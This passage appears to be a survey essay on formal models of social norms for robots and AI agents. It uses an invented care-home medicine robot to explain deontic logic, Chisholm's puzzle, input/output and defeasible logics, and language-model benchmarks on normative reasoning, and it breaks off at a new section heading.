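# Formal models of social norms for machines that work with people

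## What a social norm is, and why a machine that works with people might need a model of one

A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group mostly follow and demand of one another, such as queueing for coffee or keeping quiet in a library. Most norms are unwritten, and people learn them by watching, asking and getting them wrong. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists studied norms long before computer scientists, who took them up because they build programs and robots that share rooms and tasks with people. They need descriptions of norms exact enough for a machine to compute with. A formal model of a norm is a symbolic description of what the norm requires, of whom, in which circumstances, and what counts as breaking it.

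The running example here is an invented robot that brings evening medicine to the residents of a care home. The setting is not far-fetched. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, notes that medical robots already deliver medication and lab samples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, open with a new care-home worker who has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks, with none of it written down. The invented robot has an easier start, because its makers have given it four rules:

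1. It must visit each resident with medicine before nine.
2. If it visits a resident, it must announce the visit aloud.
3. If it does not visit a resident, it must not announce a visit.
4. It must make no noise near a sleeping resident.

Rules 2 and 4 conflict if a resident is asleep at ten to nine, and rule 3 applies only after the robot has missed a visit, which already breaches rule 1. We also assume that the staff follow these rules themselves and insist that others do too. Without that assumption, the four rules would only be instructions to a machine.

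### The working definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action A in a context C, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that each other follow it. They call how widely the instruction is followed the norm's prevalence, and how strongly people insist on it the norm's normative demand. They contrast taking milk in a coffee shop, a widespread preference that nobody insists others share, with getting in line to order, which is a norm because the people in line expect it of whoever walks in. The two behaviors might be equally common, so counting the customers who do each would not be enough to tell the norm from the preference.

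Prevalence and demand usually rise together, but not always. While a community's norms are changing, people may keep insisting on a practice that fewer and fewer of them follow. And when a practice benefits whoever follows it, nearly everyone may keep it up even though nobody insists on it very much.

Malle and colleagues also distinguish representing a norm from complying with it. An agent represents a norm if it knows that people follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. It complies if it also tries to follow the instruction for that reason. By this standard, a robot hard-wired to greet at every bedroom door behaves as rule 2 requires without complying with it. Unlike a robot that complies, it will keep greeting after the home drops the practice.

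Other researchers dispute parts of this definition. Malle and colleagues leave out sanctions because a community might keep a norm so well that nobody ever had to punish anyone. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. If nobody in the home has ever made a noise at a sleeper's bedside, nobody has ever been told off for it. The 2019 definition still counts this as a norm, while the *NormGym* definition makes it hard to tell. The definitions differ less if "backed by" covers sanctions that people would impose. Li and colleagues include sanctions for a practical reason, which is that newcomers in their simulated communities have to work out a hidden norm from what others do and who is penalised. Sanctions are therefore good evidence of a norm, but that seems a poor reason to make them part of the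 definition, because it would then fit a norm less well the more consistently people followed it.

Definitions also differ on whether a norm must be widely followed. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) holds that a norm exists where a significant proportion of a group accepts a principle, and that it can persist even when people widely fail to act on it. The paper imagines a society whose members accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools but persistently do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites a 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. The norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone, even though there was no sharing to observe. A robot in a care home will mostly encounter norms that people do follow, so the working definition is adequate here,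 but these cases matter for any argument that infers predictable behaviour from norms.

### Habits, conventions, values and laws

A habit is something people do regularly without regard to what others do or expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is brushing one's teeth in the morning. A nurse who always starts her round at the east end of the corridor has a habit, and nobody could reproach her for starting at the west end.

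Conventions are harder to tell from norms. Southwood and Eriksson set out the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account, which defines a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem. Almost everyone conforms to it, expects others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as others do, although a different regularity would have worked too. For example, staff in the home might all push their trolleys on the left of the corridor. Lewis thought that any convention is also a socially enforced norm. Southwood and Eriksson disagree, arguing that a norm, unlike a convention, can survive after people stop conforming to it or stop wanting to. Every Australian might secretly prefer to go naked on the beach and still accept that one must not. They grant that conventions often turn into norms. Once everybody keeps left, a trolley on the right can knock someone over, so colleagues will object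 to it.

A norm concerns a particular action in a particular context, whereas values such as fairness or dignity cover many kinds of action in many settings. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) describes three levels, in which concrete rules (don't eat with your fingers) put mid-level principles (be polite to the elderly) into practice, and these principles do the same for abstract values such as respect. For example, a concrete rule to announce a visit at a resident's door would serve the value of respect.

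Social norms are informal in the sense that they need no written text to be effective. Officials can amend a law, but nobody can repeal a norm by signing a document. Laws do sometimes codify norms, as *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Computer scientists often use the word "norm" more broadly. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), counts traffic laws as legal norms, queueing as a social norm and fairness in automated decisions as an ethical norm. This broad usage does little harm when the question is what a machine must do, but it becomes awkward when the question is who may change the rule or who enforces it.

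### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Deontic logics, which deal with norms, sort them into obligations (what an agent must do), prohibitions (what it must not do) and permissions (what it may do). Rules 1 and 2 are obligations, and rules 3 and 4 are prohibitions. The robot might also have permission to visit the residents in any order.

Malle and colleagues describe how each kind of norm affects a machine's planning. An obligation gives the machine a goal, with a priority that depends on how strongly the community demands it. A prohibition makes the machine abandon a goal if pursuing it would involve a banned step or consequence. A permission lets the machine keep a goal it already has. Obligations and prohibitions also vary in strength. In English, obligations range from "suggested" to "required", and prohibitions from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Rule 1 is presumably near the top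 of its scale, since a missed dose can do real damage, and rule 2 is presumably somewhere lower.

An agent commits a violation when it fails to do what an obligation requires or does what a prohibition rules out. Violations have to be possible. In Li and colleagues' simulated communities, a newcomer can always take the forbidden step and incurs a penalty afterwards. Similarly, the robot's loudspeaker still works in a dark bedroom. A sanction is a response that penalises a violation. Among people, sanctions range from a correction or a disapproving look, through gossip and ostracism, to physical violence. The robot might be hissed at by the night nurse, reported to the manager, or kept in the storeroom for a week, but the hiss has no effect unless the robot can recognise it as disapproval.

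### Two senses of "normative network"

Researchers use the phrase "normative network" for two different things. One is a network of norms in a mind. In *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017), DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, announced the results of a project it had funded at Brown and Tufts universities. Its programme manager, Reza Ghanadan, described norms that are grouped because they apply in the same contexts, and that are triggered by particular features of a situation. Malle and colleagues have begun to sketch such networks from people's answers about everyday scenes. In their version, each node is an instruction, and each link is the probability that the same context calls up both instructions it joins. A darkened bedroom might call up both "make no noise" and "leave the light off".

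The other is a network of parties who owe each other things. Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2012), treats a norm as a directed relationship between two participants in an organisation. For example, the robot owes the nurse a finished round by nine, and the nurse owes a resident a check if the robot reports that the resident refused the medicine. The organisation can hear complaints and impose sanctions, up to cancelling a participant's membership. In Singh's account, it needs these powers because participants are autonomous and any of them can violate a norm.

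Rule 1 is a node in the mental network and a link in the organisational one. A designer would use the mental network to find out which other rules apply in this room, and the organisational network to find out who is entitled to complain.

### The robot's round as a decision process

Many formal models place norms inside a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of choice over time. The process has a set of states, each of which contains everything relevant at one moment. For the robot, this includes the time, its position, who is asleep, and which residents have had a visit (without that record it could not apply rule 3). In each state the robot can take actions such as rolling on, speaking, handing over a cup or waiting. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. For example, if the robot speaks at a sleeper's bedside, the chance that the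 sleeper wakes might be 0.6. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there. A reward assigns a number to each step, perhaps 10 points for a delivery and minus 1 for every minute in the corridor. A policy specifies an action for every state, and solving the process means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

So far there are no norms in it. Li and colleagues bring them in through the reward:

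$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\omega$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $\omega$ is 1 if the step draws a sanction and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot can deliver a dose only by speaking at a sleeper's bedside, the delivery is worth 10, and a sanction is certain. With $\lambda = 4$, speaking earns 6 and moving on earns 0, so the best policy breaks rule 4 every time. With $\lambda$ above 10, the robot stays silent and the resident goes without the medicine. Someone therefore has to choose $\lambda$, which determines how much task reward is enough for the robot to break a rule.

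Alcaraz describes another design, a labelled Markov decision process, in which each state the agent visits has a set of labels. Constitutive norms, rules that make one thing count as another, then turn the labels into a verdict. For instance, speech within two metres of a sleeper might count as noise near a sleeper, and so as a violation of rule 4. The agent adjusts its policy in response to the verdict.

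### From norms to trust

A programmer could write four rules directly into the robot's software, so a model may not be necessary for so few. The case for a model is that there are too many norms for anyone to list in advance. Ghanadan told DARPA's readers that there seems to be an enormous number of norms, that only a few apply in any one situation, and that they conflict with one another and keep changing.

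A machine that is to follow norms might need a model of them. The usual reason given for having it follow them is trust. DARPA held that robots must be able to apply human norms if people are to consider them safe and trustworthy collaborators, and Alcaraz warns that ignoring norms can lead to misunderstandings, lack of trust or danger. Both state this as a premise, but it is a chain of claims, each of which still needs testing.

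The argument begins with the claim that shared norms make conduct predictable. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* claims that people become far more predictable to one another once they know their community's norms. This is plausible where most people follow the norms. In the swimming-pool society, though, someone who knew the norm would be better at predicting what people condemn than what they do. To predict a robot's conduct this way, residents would also have to know which norms it follows. A fair test would compare how well they predict its next move with and without that knowledge.

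The argument continues that prediction allows coordination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on normative cognition, knowing the local norms helps people join in collective activities, from producing food to dealing with outsiders. A nurse who knows that the robot will finish by nine can plan to put the lights out then, but a reliable timetable would let her do the same. Southwood and Eriksson observe that coordination needs dependable information about what others will do, and a convention can supply this without anyone making demands of others. So this claim may well hold up when tested and still support only making robots predictable, whether or not they follow norms.

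Unlike a timetable, a stated norm might let people hold someone to account. Southwood and Eriksson hold that this is the main function of norms, which give people a recognised right to demand things of each other. Van Schoelandt, in *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, argues that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the relevant demands, and that shared social norms can provide a basis for this expectation. A resident woken by the robot can point to rule 4, but it is less clear whom she should hold to account. Malle and Scheutz report that people readily blame a robot that violates a norm, but add that the blame can regulate the robot's behaviour only if it can learn from it. If it can't, her complaint has to go to the nurse, the home or the manufacturer.

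People might not trust even a robot that is predictable, well coordinated and answerable to somebody. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) presents a sociological view in which trust creates obligations on both sides and entitles each to make claims on the other. The paper describes it as incongruous for a person to say to a robot, "Treat me the way I deserve to be treated!" If that is right, a resident may come to rely on the robot as she relies on the lift, which is different from trusting it as she trusts the nurse. *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a set of course slides by Singh (2025), gives norms a more modest role as a standard by which participants judge how trustworthy others are. On that view, norms help people trust those who deserve it, and a robot that keeps falling short of them will rightly lose people's trust. Experiments on whether following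 norms raises people's trust in robots are discussed later.

Before anyone can test such claims, they need to settle what the machine's model represents, and researchers have given four main answers. Deontic logicians write norms as formulas and deduce from them what an agent must, must not or may do, including what it must do after it has broken a rule. Singh and others who study organisations of people and software treat norms as relationships between particular parties, who can create, discharge or violate them. Psychologists such as Malle treat norms as networks of instructions in people's minds that a context activates together. Game theorists, and some philosophers and computer scientists, explain a norm as a pattern of behaviour that lasts because people expect one another to follow it and penalise those who do not.

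## Norms as obligations in a logic

*Deontic Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) describes deontic logic as the branch of symbolic logic most concerned with how notions such as "permitted", "obligatory" and "ought" contribute to "what follows from what".

The main attraction for the makers of a care-home robot is that they can check its rules before it starts work. The conflict between rules 2 and 4 is easy to spot, but nobody would find every such conflict by reading four hundred rules from the manager, the pharmacist and the manufacturer. A program can search a formal rule set for situations that yield contradictory duties. The derivations are also useful once the robot is working. If it stays silent at a bedside, the night nurse can look up the derivation to see which facts and rules led to the silence and, if the silence was a mistake, which of them was wrong.

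Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, make a similar case for using formal methods to design groups of software agents. Graphical notations help engineers from different backgrounds communicate, but they make errors easy. A logic with a complete set of axioms guarantees that the framework is consistent. Without that guarantee, a programmer could just as easily implement an inconsistent framework, which would be useless. The guarantee covers only the logic, so the home's own rules still need a separate check. They also point out that an agent with a logic can store a few basic facts and derive the rest. For example, from "bikes count as vehicles" and "vehicles may not enter public parks", it can derive that bikes may not enter public parks.

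### Standard deontic logic

Most of the systems in this field are reactions to standard deontic logic, which adds a single operator to ordinary logic. If $p$ is a statement such as "the robot visits", then $Op$ means that it is obligatory that $p$. The operators for "forbidden" and "permitted" are abbreviations:

$$Fp := O\neg p \qquad\qquad Pp := \neg O\neg p$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", so an act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. The formulas below also use $\wedge$ for "and", $\vee$ for "or" and $\to$ for "if … then".

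Logicians define when $Op$ is true using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Relative to each world, some worlds are ideal, meaning everything in them is as it ought to be. $Op$ is true if $p$ holds in all the ideal worlds, $Pp$ if it holds in at least one, and $Fp$ if it holds in none. So the robot must visit the resident in room 7 tonight if it visits her in every ideal world, whatever it actually does.

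Two axioms matter for what follows. Logicians call them K and D:

$$\text{K:}\quad O(p\to q)\to(Op\to Oq) \qquad\qquad \text{D:}\quad \neg(Op\wedge O\neg p)$$

K lets duties combine. If every ideal world contains a visit, and every ideal world with a visit contains an announcement, then every ideal world contains an announcement. Under D, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, because logicians assume that there is always at least one ideal world, and $p$ cannot be both true and false there.

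Defining obligations by ideal worlds also produces some results that few English speakers would accept. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known ones. In Ross's paradox, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because "post or burn" is true wherever "post" is. The second result concerns permission. Someone told "you may eat an apple or a banana" normally understands that she may eat an apple, but this does not follow in standard deontic logic. Ross's paradox is harmless to a robot that keeps track of the original duty, but it would be dangerous in a program that treated "deliver the pills or flush them" as an instruction and chose the easier option.

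### Chisholm's puzzle on the medicine round

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a more serious problem in 1963, and the robot's first three rules are enough to reproduce it. Suppose that it is five to nine, the robot's battery is almost flat, and it has turned back to its charger. It will not visit the resident in room 7 tonight. Let $v$ stand for "the robot visits her" and $a$ for "the robot announces a visit to her". The rules and the fact become:

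1. $Ov$ (it must visit)
2. $O(v\to a)$ (it must be that if it visits, it announces)
3. $\neg v\to O\neg a$ (if it does not visit, it must not announce)
4. $\neg v$ (it does not visit)

The contradiction takes four more steps:

5. $Ov\to Oa$, from line 2 by axiom K
6. $Oa$, from lines 1 and 5
7. $O\neg a$, from lines 3 and 4
8. $Oa\wedge O\neg a$, from lines 6 and 7, which axiom D rules out

The staff would see no contradiction here. The robot ought to have gone to room 7, but since it isn't going, it shouldn't tell the resident that it is on its way.

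Every step is valid, so a premise must be wrong. If $O$ means "in all ideal worlds", line 6 is correct, because in an ideal world the robot comes and announces itself. Line 7 is wrong because it puts the robot's silence into the ideal worlds, whereas rule 3 concerns worlds in which the robot has already failed. The mistake enters with line 3, which translates a duty for a second-best situation into a claim about the best ones. But the robot needs the conclusion $O\neg a$ tonight, and standard deontic logic has no other way to express it.

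Rule 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once another obligation has been broken. Any rule about apologies, fines or repairs is of this kind, so a logic that can't handle such obligations would fail on much of any real rule book. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives as an example Article 20 of the European Union's AI law, which requires a provider that has not met its obligations to take corrective action.

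The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through several quick fixes, using a broken promise and an apology. Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction, but lines 6 and 7 remain and together make everything obligatory, from singing to setting off the fire alarm. Rewriting line 3 as $O(\neg v\to\neg a)$ makes it redundant. It then follows from line 1 alone, since "if the robot does not visit, then…" is trivially true in worlds where it does visit. By the same reasoning, the robot ought to set off the fire alarm if it misses a visit. Rewriting line 2 as $v\to Oa$ makes that line redundant, because it then follows from line 4. The obligations $Ov$ and $O\neg a$ also still hold, and they combine into $O(v\wedge\neg a)$, a consistent duty to visit silently that nobody in the home asked for. Philosophers call this kind of result the pragmatic oddity.

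Another option is to weaken the logic until step 5 fails. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) starts from a very weak system by the logician Brian Chellas, often presented as an answer to these paradoxes, which allows conflicting duties without making everything obligatory. In this system, $Ov$ and $O(v\to a)$ do not imply $Oa$, so only the duty to keep silent remains. This is a serious drawback, because even a robot with a full battery that has missed nothing could not combine rules 1 and 2.

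Some logicians have tried to separate the duties by time, with one in force before the failure and the other after it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) points out that this cannot work for every version of the puzzle. In one version, there ought to be no dogs and, if there are none, no warning signs. A dog and its sign can be present at the same time, so time cannot separate the duties. The paper instead writes norms as constraints that other norms can pre-empt, an idea also used in defeasible logic, discussed below.

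### Conditional obligation and ranked worlds

A more thorough repair ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and not ideal. It also replaces $O$ with a two-place operator. $O(A\mid C)$ means that $A$ is obligatory given $C$, and it is true if $A$ holds in all the best of the worlds where $C$ holds. Van der Torre and Tan describe contrary-to-duty obligations as referring to sub-ideal circumstances, which a ranking can represent.

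For room 7, there are four kinds of world to rank:

| Rank | Robot visits | Robot announces a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

Rule 1 becomes $O(v\mid\top)$, where $\top$ is a statement that is always true, so the condition excludes no worlds. The robot visits in the best world, which is in the first row, so the rule holds. Rule 2 becomes $O(a\mid v)$. The first two rows contain the worlds with a visit, and the robot announces in the better one. Rule 3 becomes $O(\neg a\mid\neg v)$. The last two rows contain the worlds without a visit, and the robot keeps quiet in the better one. All three rules are true together, and none follows from the others. $O(a\mid\top)$ is also true, but it does not contradict $O(\neg a\mid\neg v)$ because the two have different conditions.

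The rules do not determine the whole ranking. The second row could move to the bottom and all three rules would still be true. Somebody has to decide that a silent delivery is better than no delivery, which requires knowing what the medicine is for.

A robot also has to derive actual duties from conditional ones. If it could do so whenever the condition was true, the puzzle would return, because $\top$ and $\neg v$ are both true, and the first would give it a duty to announce while the second would give it a duty not to. Carmo and Jones (2002), whose system the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perhaps the most sophisticated of its kind, allow this step only when the condition is fixed and the duty can still be carried out. They also distinguish actual from ideal obligations. By five to nine, the robot's decision has fixed the missed visit, but the robot can still choose whether to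 announce, so it has an actual obligation not to announce. It also has an ideal obligation to visit and announce, because it could still have visited had it decided otherwise.

The encyclopedia objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. The two kinds cannot both guide it, since no world satisfies both. This is a fair complaint about English, but it matters less for a robot, because its makers can stipulate that actual obligations guide its actions and ideal ones go into the log of what went wrong.

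Ranked worlds handle exceptions less well. Suppose we add that the robot must not announce its visit when the resident is asleep ($s$), written $O(\neg a\mid v\wedge s)$. This is consistent with $O(a\mid v)$ only if the resident is awake in all the best worlds with a visit. It follows that if the robot visits, the resident ought to be awake. The model treats her sleep as a violation because a single ranking cannot distinguish an exceptional case from a bad one. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) is part of current work on adding exceptions to such logics.

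### Input/output logic

Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, object instead that deontic logicians routinely apply "not" and "or" to norms as if they were statements, even though philosophers widely accept that norms are neither true nor false. People can obey or break the norm "announce your visit", or judge it by other norms, but it makes no sense to call it true. Input/output logic avoids this problem by treating a norm as a pair $(c,d)$, in which $c$ is a condition and $d$ is what the norm demands under that condition. A set $G$ of such pairs takes facts as input and gives duties as output.

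In the simplest version, the user first adds to the facts $A$ everything that follows from them logically, then collects the demands of every norm whose condition is now present, and finally adds everything that follows from those demands. If $Cn$ stands for "all logical consequences of", the whole operation is

$$out_1(G,A)=Cn(G(Cn(A)))$$

The facts themselves do not automatically come out as duties. That a resident is asleep does not imply that she ought to be.

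The handout *Input/output logic* by Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015) sets out three stronger versions. $out_2$ adds reasoning by cases, so if the robot knows only that a resident is either asleep or praying, and norms require silence in both cases, it must be silent. $out_3$ feeds duties back in as further inputs, and $out_4$ does both.

The robot's first three rules are the pairs $(\top,v)$, $(v,a)$ and $(\neg v,\neg a)$. On an ordinary evening, with no facts about room 7 yet, $out_1$ yields only the duty to visit. $out_3$ feeds $v$ back in, which triggers the second pair, so it yields the duties to visit and to announce, as we want. With a flat battery the input is $\neg v$, and neither version gives a sensible answer. $out_1$ yields $v$ and $\neg a$, the silent visit again. $out_3$ feeds $v$ back in alongside $\neg v$, and everything follows from the contradiction.

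Makinson and van der Torre therefore add a constraint for situations in which someone has already broken a norm. They remove just enough norms for the output to be consistent with the facts:

1. The fact is $\neg v$. Any set of norms that contains $(\top,v)$ puts out $v$, which contradicts it, so that pair has to go.
2. The largest acceptable set is therefore $\{(v,a),(\neg v,\neg a)\}$.
3. The condition of $(v,a)$ is absent and that of $(\neg v,\neg a)$ is present, so the output is $\neg a$ and whatever follows from it. The robot must not announce.

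*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles the case of a manager who has not reviewed a budget in much the same way, by requiring derived obligations to be consistent with the facts.

Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge that the result can depend on how the norms are worded. In their example, a cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog. If that is one norm and there is a dog, the procedure discards the whole norm, including the ban on fences. If the norm is split in two, the ban on fences can remain. Similarly, if the home had written "visit every resident and keep the corridor clear" as a single rule, one missed visit would release the robot from keeping the corridor clear. The makers could split every compound norm in advance, but Makinson and van der Torre say this "looks suspiciously like hacking" and doubt that it would work in more complex cases.

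They also ask whether the procedure should remove a norm when the fact that conflicts with it can still change. If a nurse could plug in a spare battery at two minutes to nine, the robot should still have its duty to visit. The logic must therefore represent which facts are settled, as Carmo and Jones's does.

The logic also distinguishes two kinds of permission. An act is negatively permitted if the norms yield no duty against it, and positively permitted if permission for it can be derived from permissions the code grants explicitly. The robot has negative permission to visit rooms in any order because no rule forbids it. If the manager writes this permission into the code, a later rule that fixes the order will create a conflict that a program can detect.

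### Defeasible deontic logic

Rules 2 and 4 raise a different problem, which arises even though nobody has broken a rule. It is ten to nine, the robot has reached a bedside with the medicine, and the resident is asleep. The staff would presumably say that rule 2 has an exception. Defeasible deontic logic, which Guido Governatori and others developed with legal rules in mind, has exceptions built in. Kaewsawee et al. (2026) call it the established response to the paradoxes of standard deontic logic in *PolicyKG*, although their program for translating institutional policies records only which rule overrides which.

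*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for a robot's planner in this logic and lists the logic's components: facts; strict rules, whose conclusions always follow; defeasible rules, written with $\Rightarrow$, whose conclusions follow unless a stronger rule blocks them; and a superiority relation, written $>$, that states which of two conflicting rules wins. An $O$ under the arrow means that the conclusion is an obligation.

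An announcement aloud is a noise, so rule 4 forbids it near a sleeper, and the programmer writes this consequence out as a rule. The robot then has:

- Facts: *visit*, *near*, *asleep*
- $r_2$: *visit* $\Rightarrow_O$ *announce*
- $r_4$: *near*, *asleep* $\Rightarrow_O$ $\neg$*announce*
- Superiority: $r_4 > r_2$

To prove a conclusion, the program must find a rule that supports it and then deal with every rule for the opposite, as *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) explains. Here is the proof that the robot must not announce:

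1. $r_4$ supports the obligation not to announce. Both its premises, *near* and *asleep*, are facts, so it applies.
2. The only rule for the opposite is $r_2$. Its premise, *visit*, is a fact, so it applies too.
3. Since $r_4 > r_2$, $r_4$ rebuts $r_2$.
4. No other rule supports announcing, so the robot has an obligation not to announce.

The program cannot prove the opposite, a duty to announce, because $r_4$ opposes $r_2$ and $r_2$ has no priority over $r_4$. If the resident wakes up, *asleep* is no longer among the facts, so $r_4$ no longer applies and $r_2$ yields a duty to announce. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Here, adding the fact that she is asleep removes the duty to announce, as an exception requires. If the programmer forgets the line $r_4 > r_2$, each rule blocks the other and the program derives no duty in either direction. This is safer than a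 contradiction, but it gives the robot no guidance on whether to announce.

The same approach also handles the flat battery. If rule 2 has the fact *visit* as its premise, it does not apply when the robot stays away, so rule 3 yields the duty to keep quiet without conflict. The logic also has a connective, $\otimes$, for making amends. A rule with the conclusion *visit* $\otimes$ *tell the nurse* obliges the robot to visit and, if it fails to, to tell the nurse.

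Under all three repairs, the robot must keep quiet on the night of the flat battery, but the repairs differ in how they treat the missed visit. With ranked worlds and in defeasible logic, the duty to visit remains alongside the fact that the robot broke it, so an inspector can see the violation directly. Constrained input/output logic removes the duty, so the inspector would have to compare the result with the original list of norms to find the violation.

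Logicians have not agreed on a single logic of obligation. Parent and van der Torre compare seven standard test cases, including Chisholm's and the cottage, by the patterns of inference each requires, and they develop a framework of many logics instead of one. Andrighetto and colleagues report that deontic logicians sometimes have to defend themselves against the charge that every principle of their subject is disputed. The book suggests that many counterexamples implicitly involve time, belief or intention. If so, the remedy may be a richer language rather than a weaker logic. This suggestion fits two of the three repairs, which involved the question of which facts are settled.

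### How well language models draw deontic inferences

Many machines that work with people will run on language models, which reason in ordinary sentences. If these models already draw the right conclusions from rules, a separate logic may be unnecessary. Researchers tested this in several ways in 2025 and 2026.

Ozeki and colleagues tested single steps of reasoning by giving five models from 2024 a set of 640 problems about obligation and permission, such as whether "you are not permitted to litter" implies "it is mandatory not to litter". GPT-4o did best, answering 84% correctly with no examples in its instructions and 97% with a worked example of each pattern. Without examples, it scored higher (94%) on matched problems about what is certain or possible, so the difficulty was not just with logical form. Its accuracy also depended on content, at 94% when the sentences agreed with common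 sense and 72% when they went against it, which is worrying for a machine that has to follow unfamiliar rules.

Some of the errors reflect the test as much as the models. Most models had trouble inferring "may" from "must", which is valid in standard deontic logic. GPT-4o, for example, answered that "you must take care of your health" does not imply "you can choose to take care of your health". Most English speakers would probably agree. The models also tended to accept Ross's inference, from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". The researchers marked this as wrong, although it is valid in standard deontic logic.

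*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the Wason selection task, a classic puzzle from psychology. The solver sees four cards and one rule, and must choose the cards that could reveal a violation. For the rule "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", those are the cards "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than one person in ten solves the abstract version about letters and numbers, but people do much better when the rule is a norm. Nine open-weight models attempted 80 problems with norms and 80 with arbitrary descriptive rules. Every model did better on the norms, by between 5 and 41 percentage points. Without being shown examples, three of the four models trained to reason at length got 97.5% to 100% of the norm problems right. The fourth got 67.5%, and the other five models got between 17.5% and 77.5%.

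Real rule books are harder for language models to apply. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks from US federal tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law. On a hard subset, models either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, which then computed the answer. The best score on the hard tax calculations was 44%, from OpenAI's o3 writing Prolog.

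Their comparison comes close to directly testing the case for logic, and the results are mixed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Prolog with example programs to imitate, its score rose from 6% to 86% on baggage fees but fell from 41% to 22% on taxes. The tax set has only 35 cases, so the margins of error are around 15 points either way. Still, the gain on baggage fees and the apparent loss on taxes suggest that translating rules into a logic helps only when the translation is right.

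The researchers compared the models' programs with correct ones on cases that three of the strongest models failed every time. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was encoding facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status. A Prolog program deduces correctly from whatever the model gives it, so it cannot fix these mistakes.

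A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put the statute in a file that the model could search with ordinary command-line tools, instead of pasting all of it into the instructions. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2 rose from 30% to 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%. The smallest open model, Qwen3.5-35B, dropped from 34% to 11%, and other open models also got worse. The GPT-5 models ran with their reasoning effort set to "none", and none of the models in these four studies was among the strongest by the end of 2026. The scores therefore probably understate what current systems can do, though the kinds of error may change less than the scores.

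A hybrid system can use a language model only for translation and leave the deduction to a theorem prover. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) describes a case with a reason to give a treatment and a reason against it. The system used Carmo and Jones's logic, which was not designed to weigh reasons. To work around this, the language model wrote a conditional obligation stating that the reason for treatment took precedence in the circumstances. The resulting proof was valid, but the model had already settled the medical question while translating.

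### Where the norms come from, and how strong they are

That example illustrates the usual objection to this approach. A logic determines what follows from a set of norms, but not where the norms come from or how much they matter. In the bedside proof, the line $r_4 > r_2$ decided the outcome, and it was given as a premise. The logic would also have allowed a careless programmer to write $r_2 > r_4$, and the robot would then have woken the resident on the basis of an equally valid proof.

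Deontic logicians mostly accept that logic does not supply the norms themselves. Andrighetto and colleagues see it as a strength that the same principles apply to directives from a moral code, a legal system or a set of traffic regulations. Makinson and van der Torre call logic the "secretarial assistant" of a set of norms, because it prepares the information that goes in and unpacks what comes out but does not create the norms. This answers the charge that deontic logic has failed at its task, but a robot's makers still have to get the norms from somewhere else.

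Olson tries to supply part of what is missing. His thesis presents a defeasible calculus for working out which norms a person believes in from what they say, even when their statements conflict. He combines it with a mathematical theory of evidence that pools many people's statements and allows for ambiguity and unreliable speakers. It seems right to take the norms from testimony and use the logic to organise them, though this approach can only capture norms that people can put into words.

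Norms make demands of different strengths, and strength is harder to add to the logic. The superiority relation ranks rules but does not record how far apart they are. It can express that silence takes priority over announcing, but not whether silence is slightly or vastly more important. If a resident needs her heart medicine and will not get it unless the robot wakes her, someone at the home has to foresee the case and write another rule with a higher priority.

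The formulas also omit who owes the duty and to whom. $Ov$ means only that a visit ought to take place. Logicians can assign the duty to the robot by adding an operator for agency, but the formula still doesn't specify who is entitled to the visit, who may complain if it doesn't happen, or who can release the robot from its duty.

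## Norms as relations between members of an organisation

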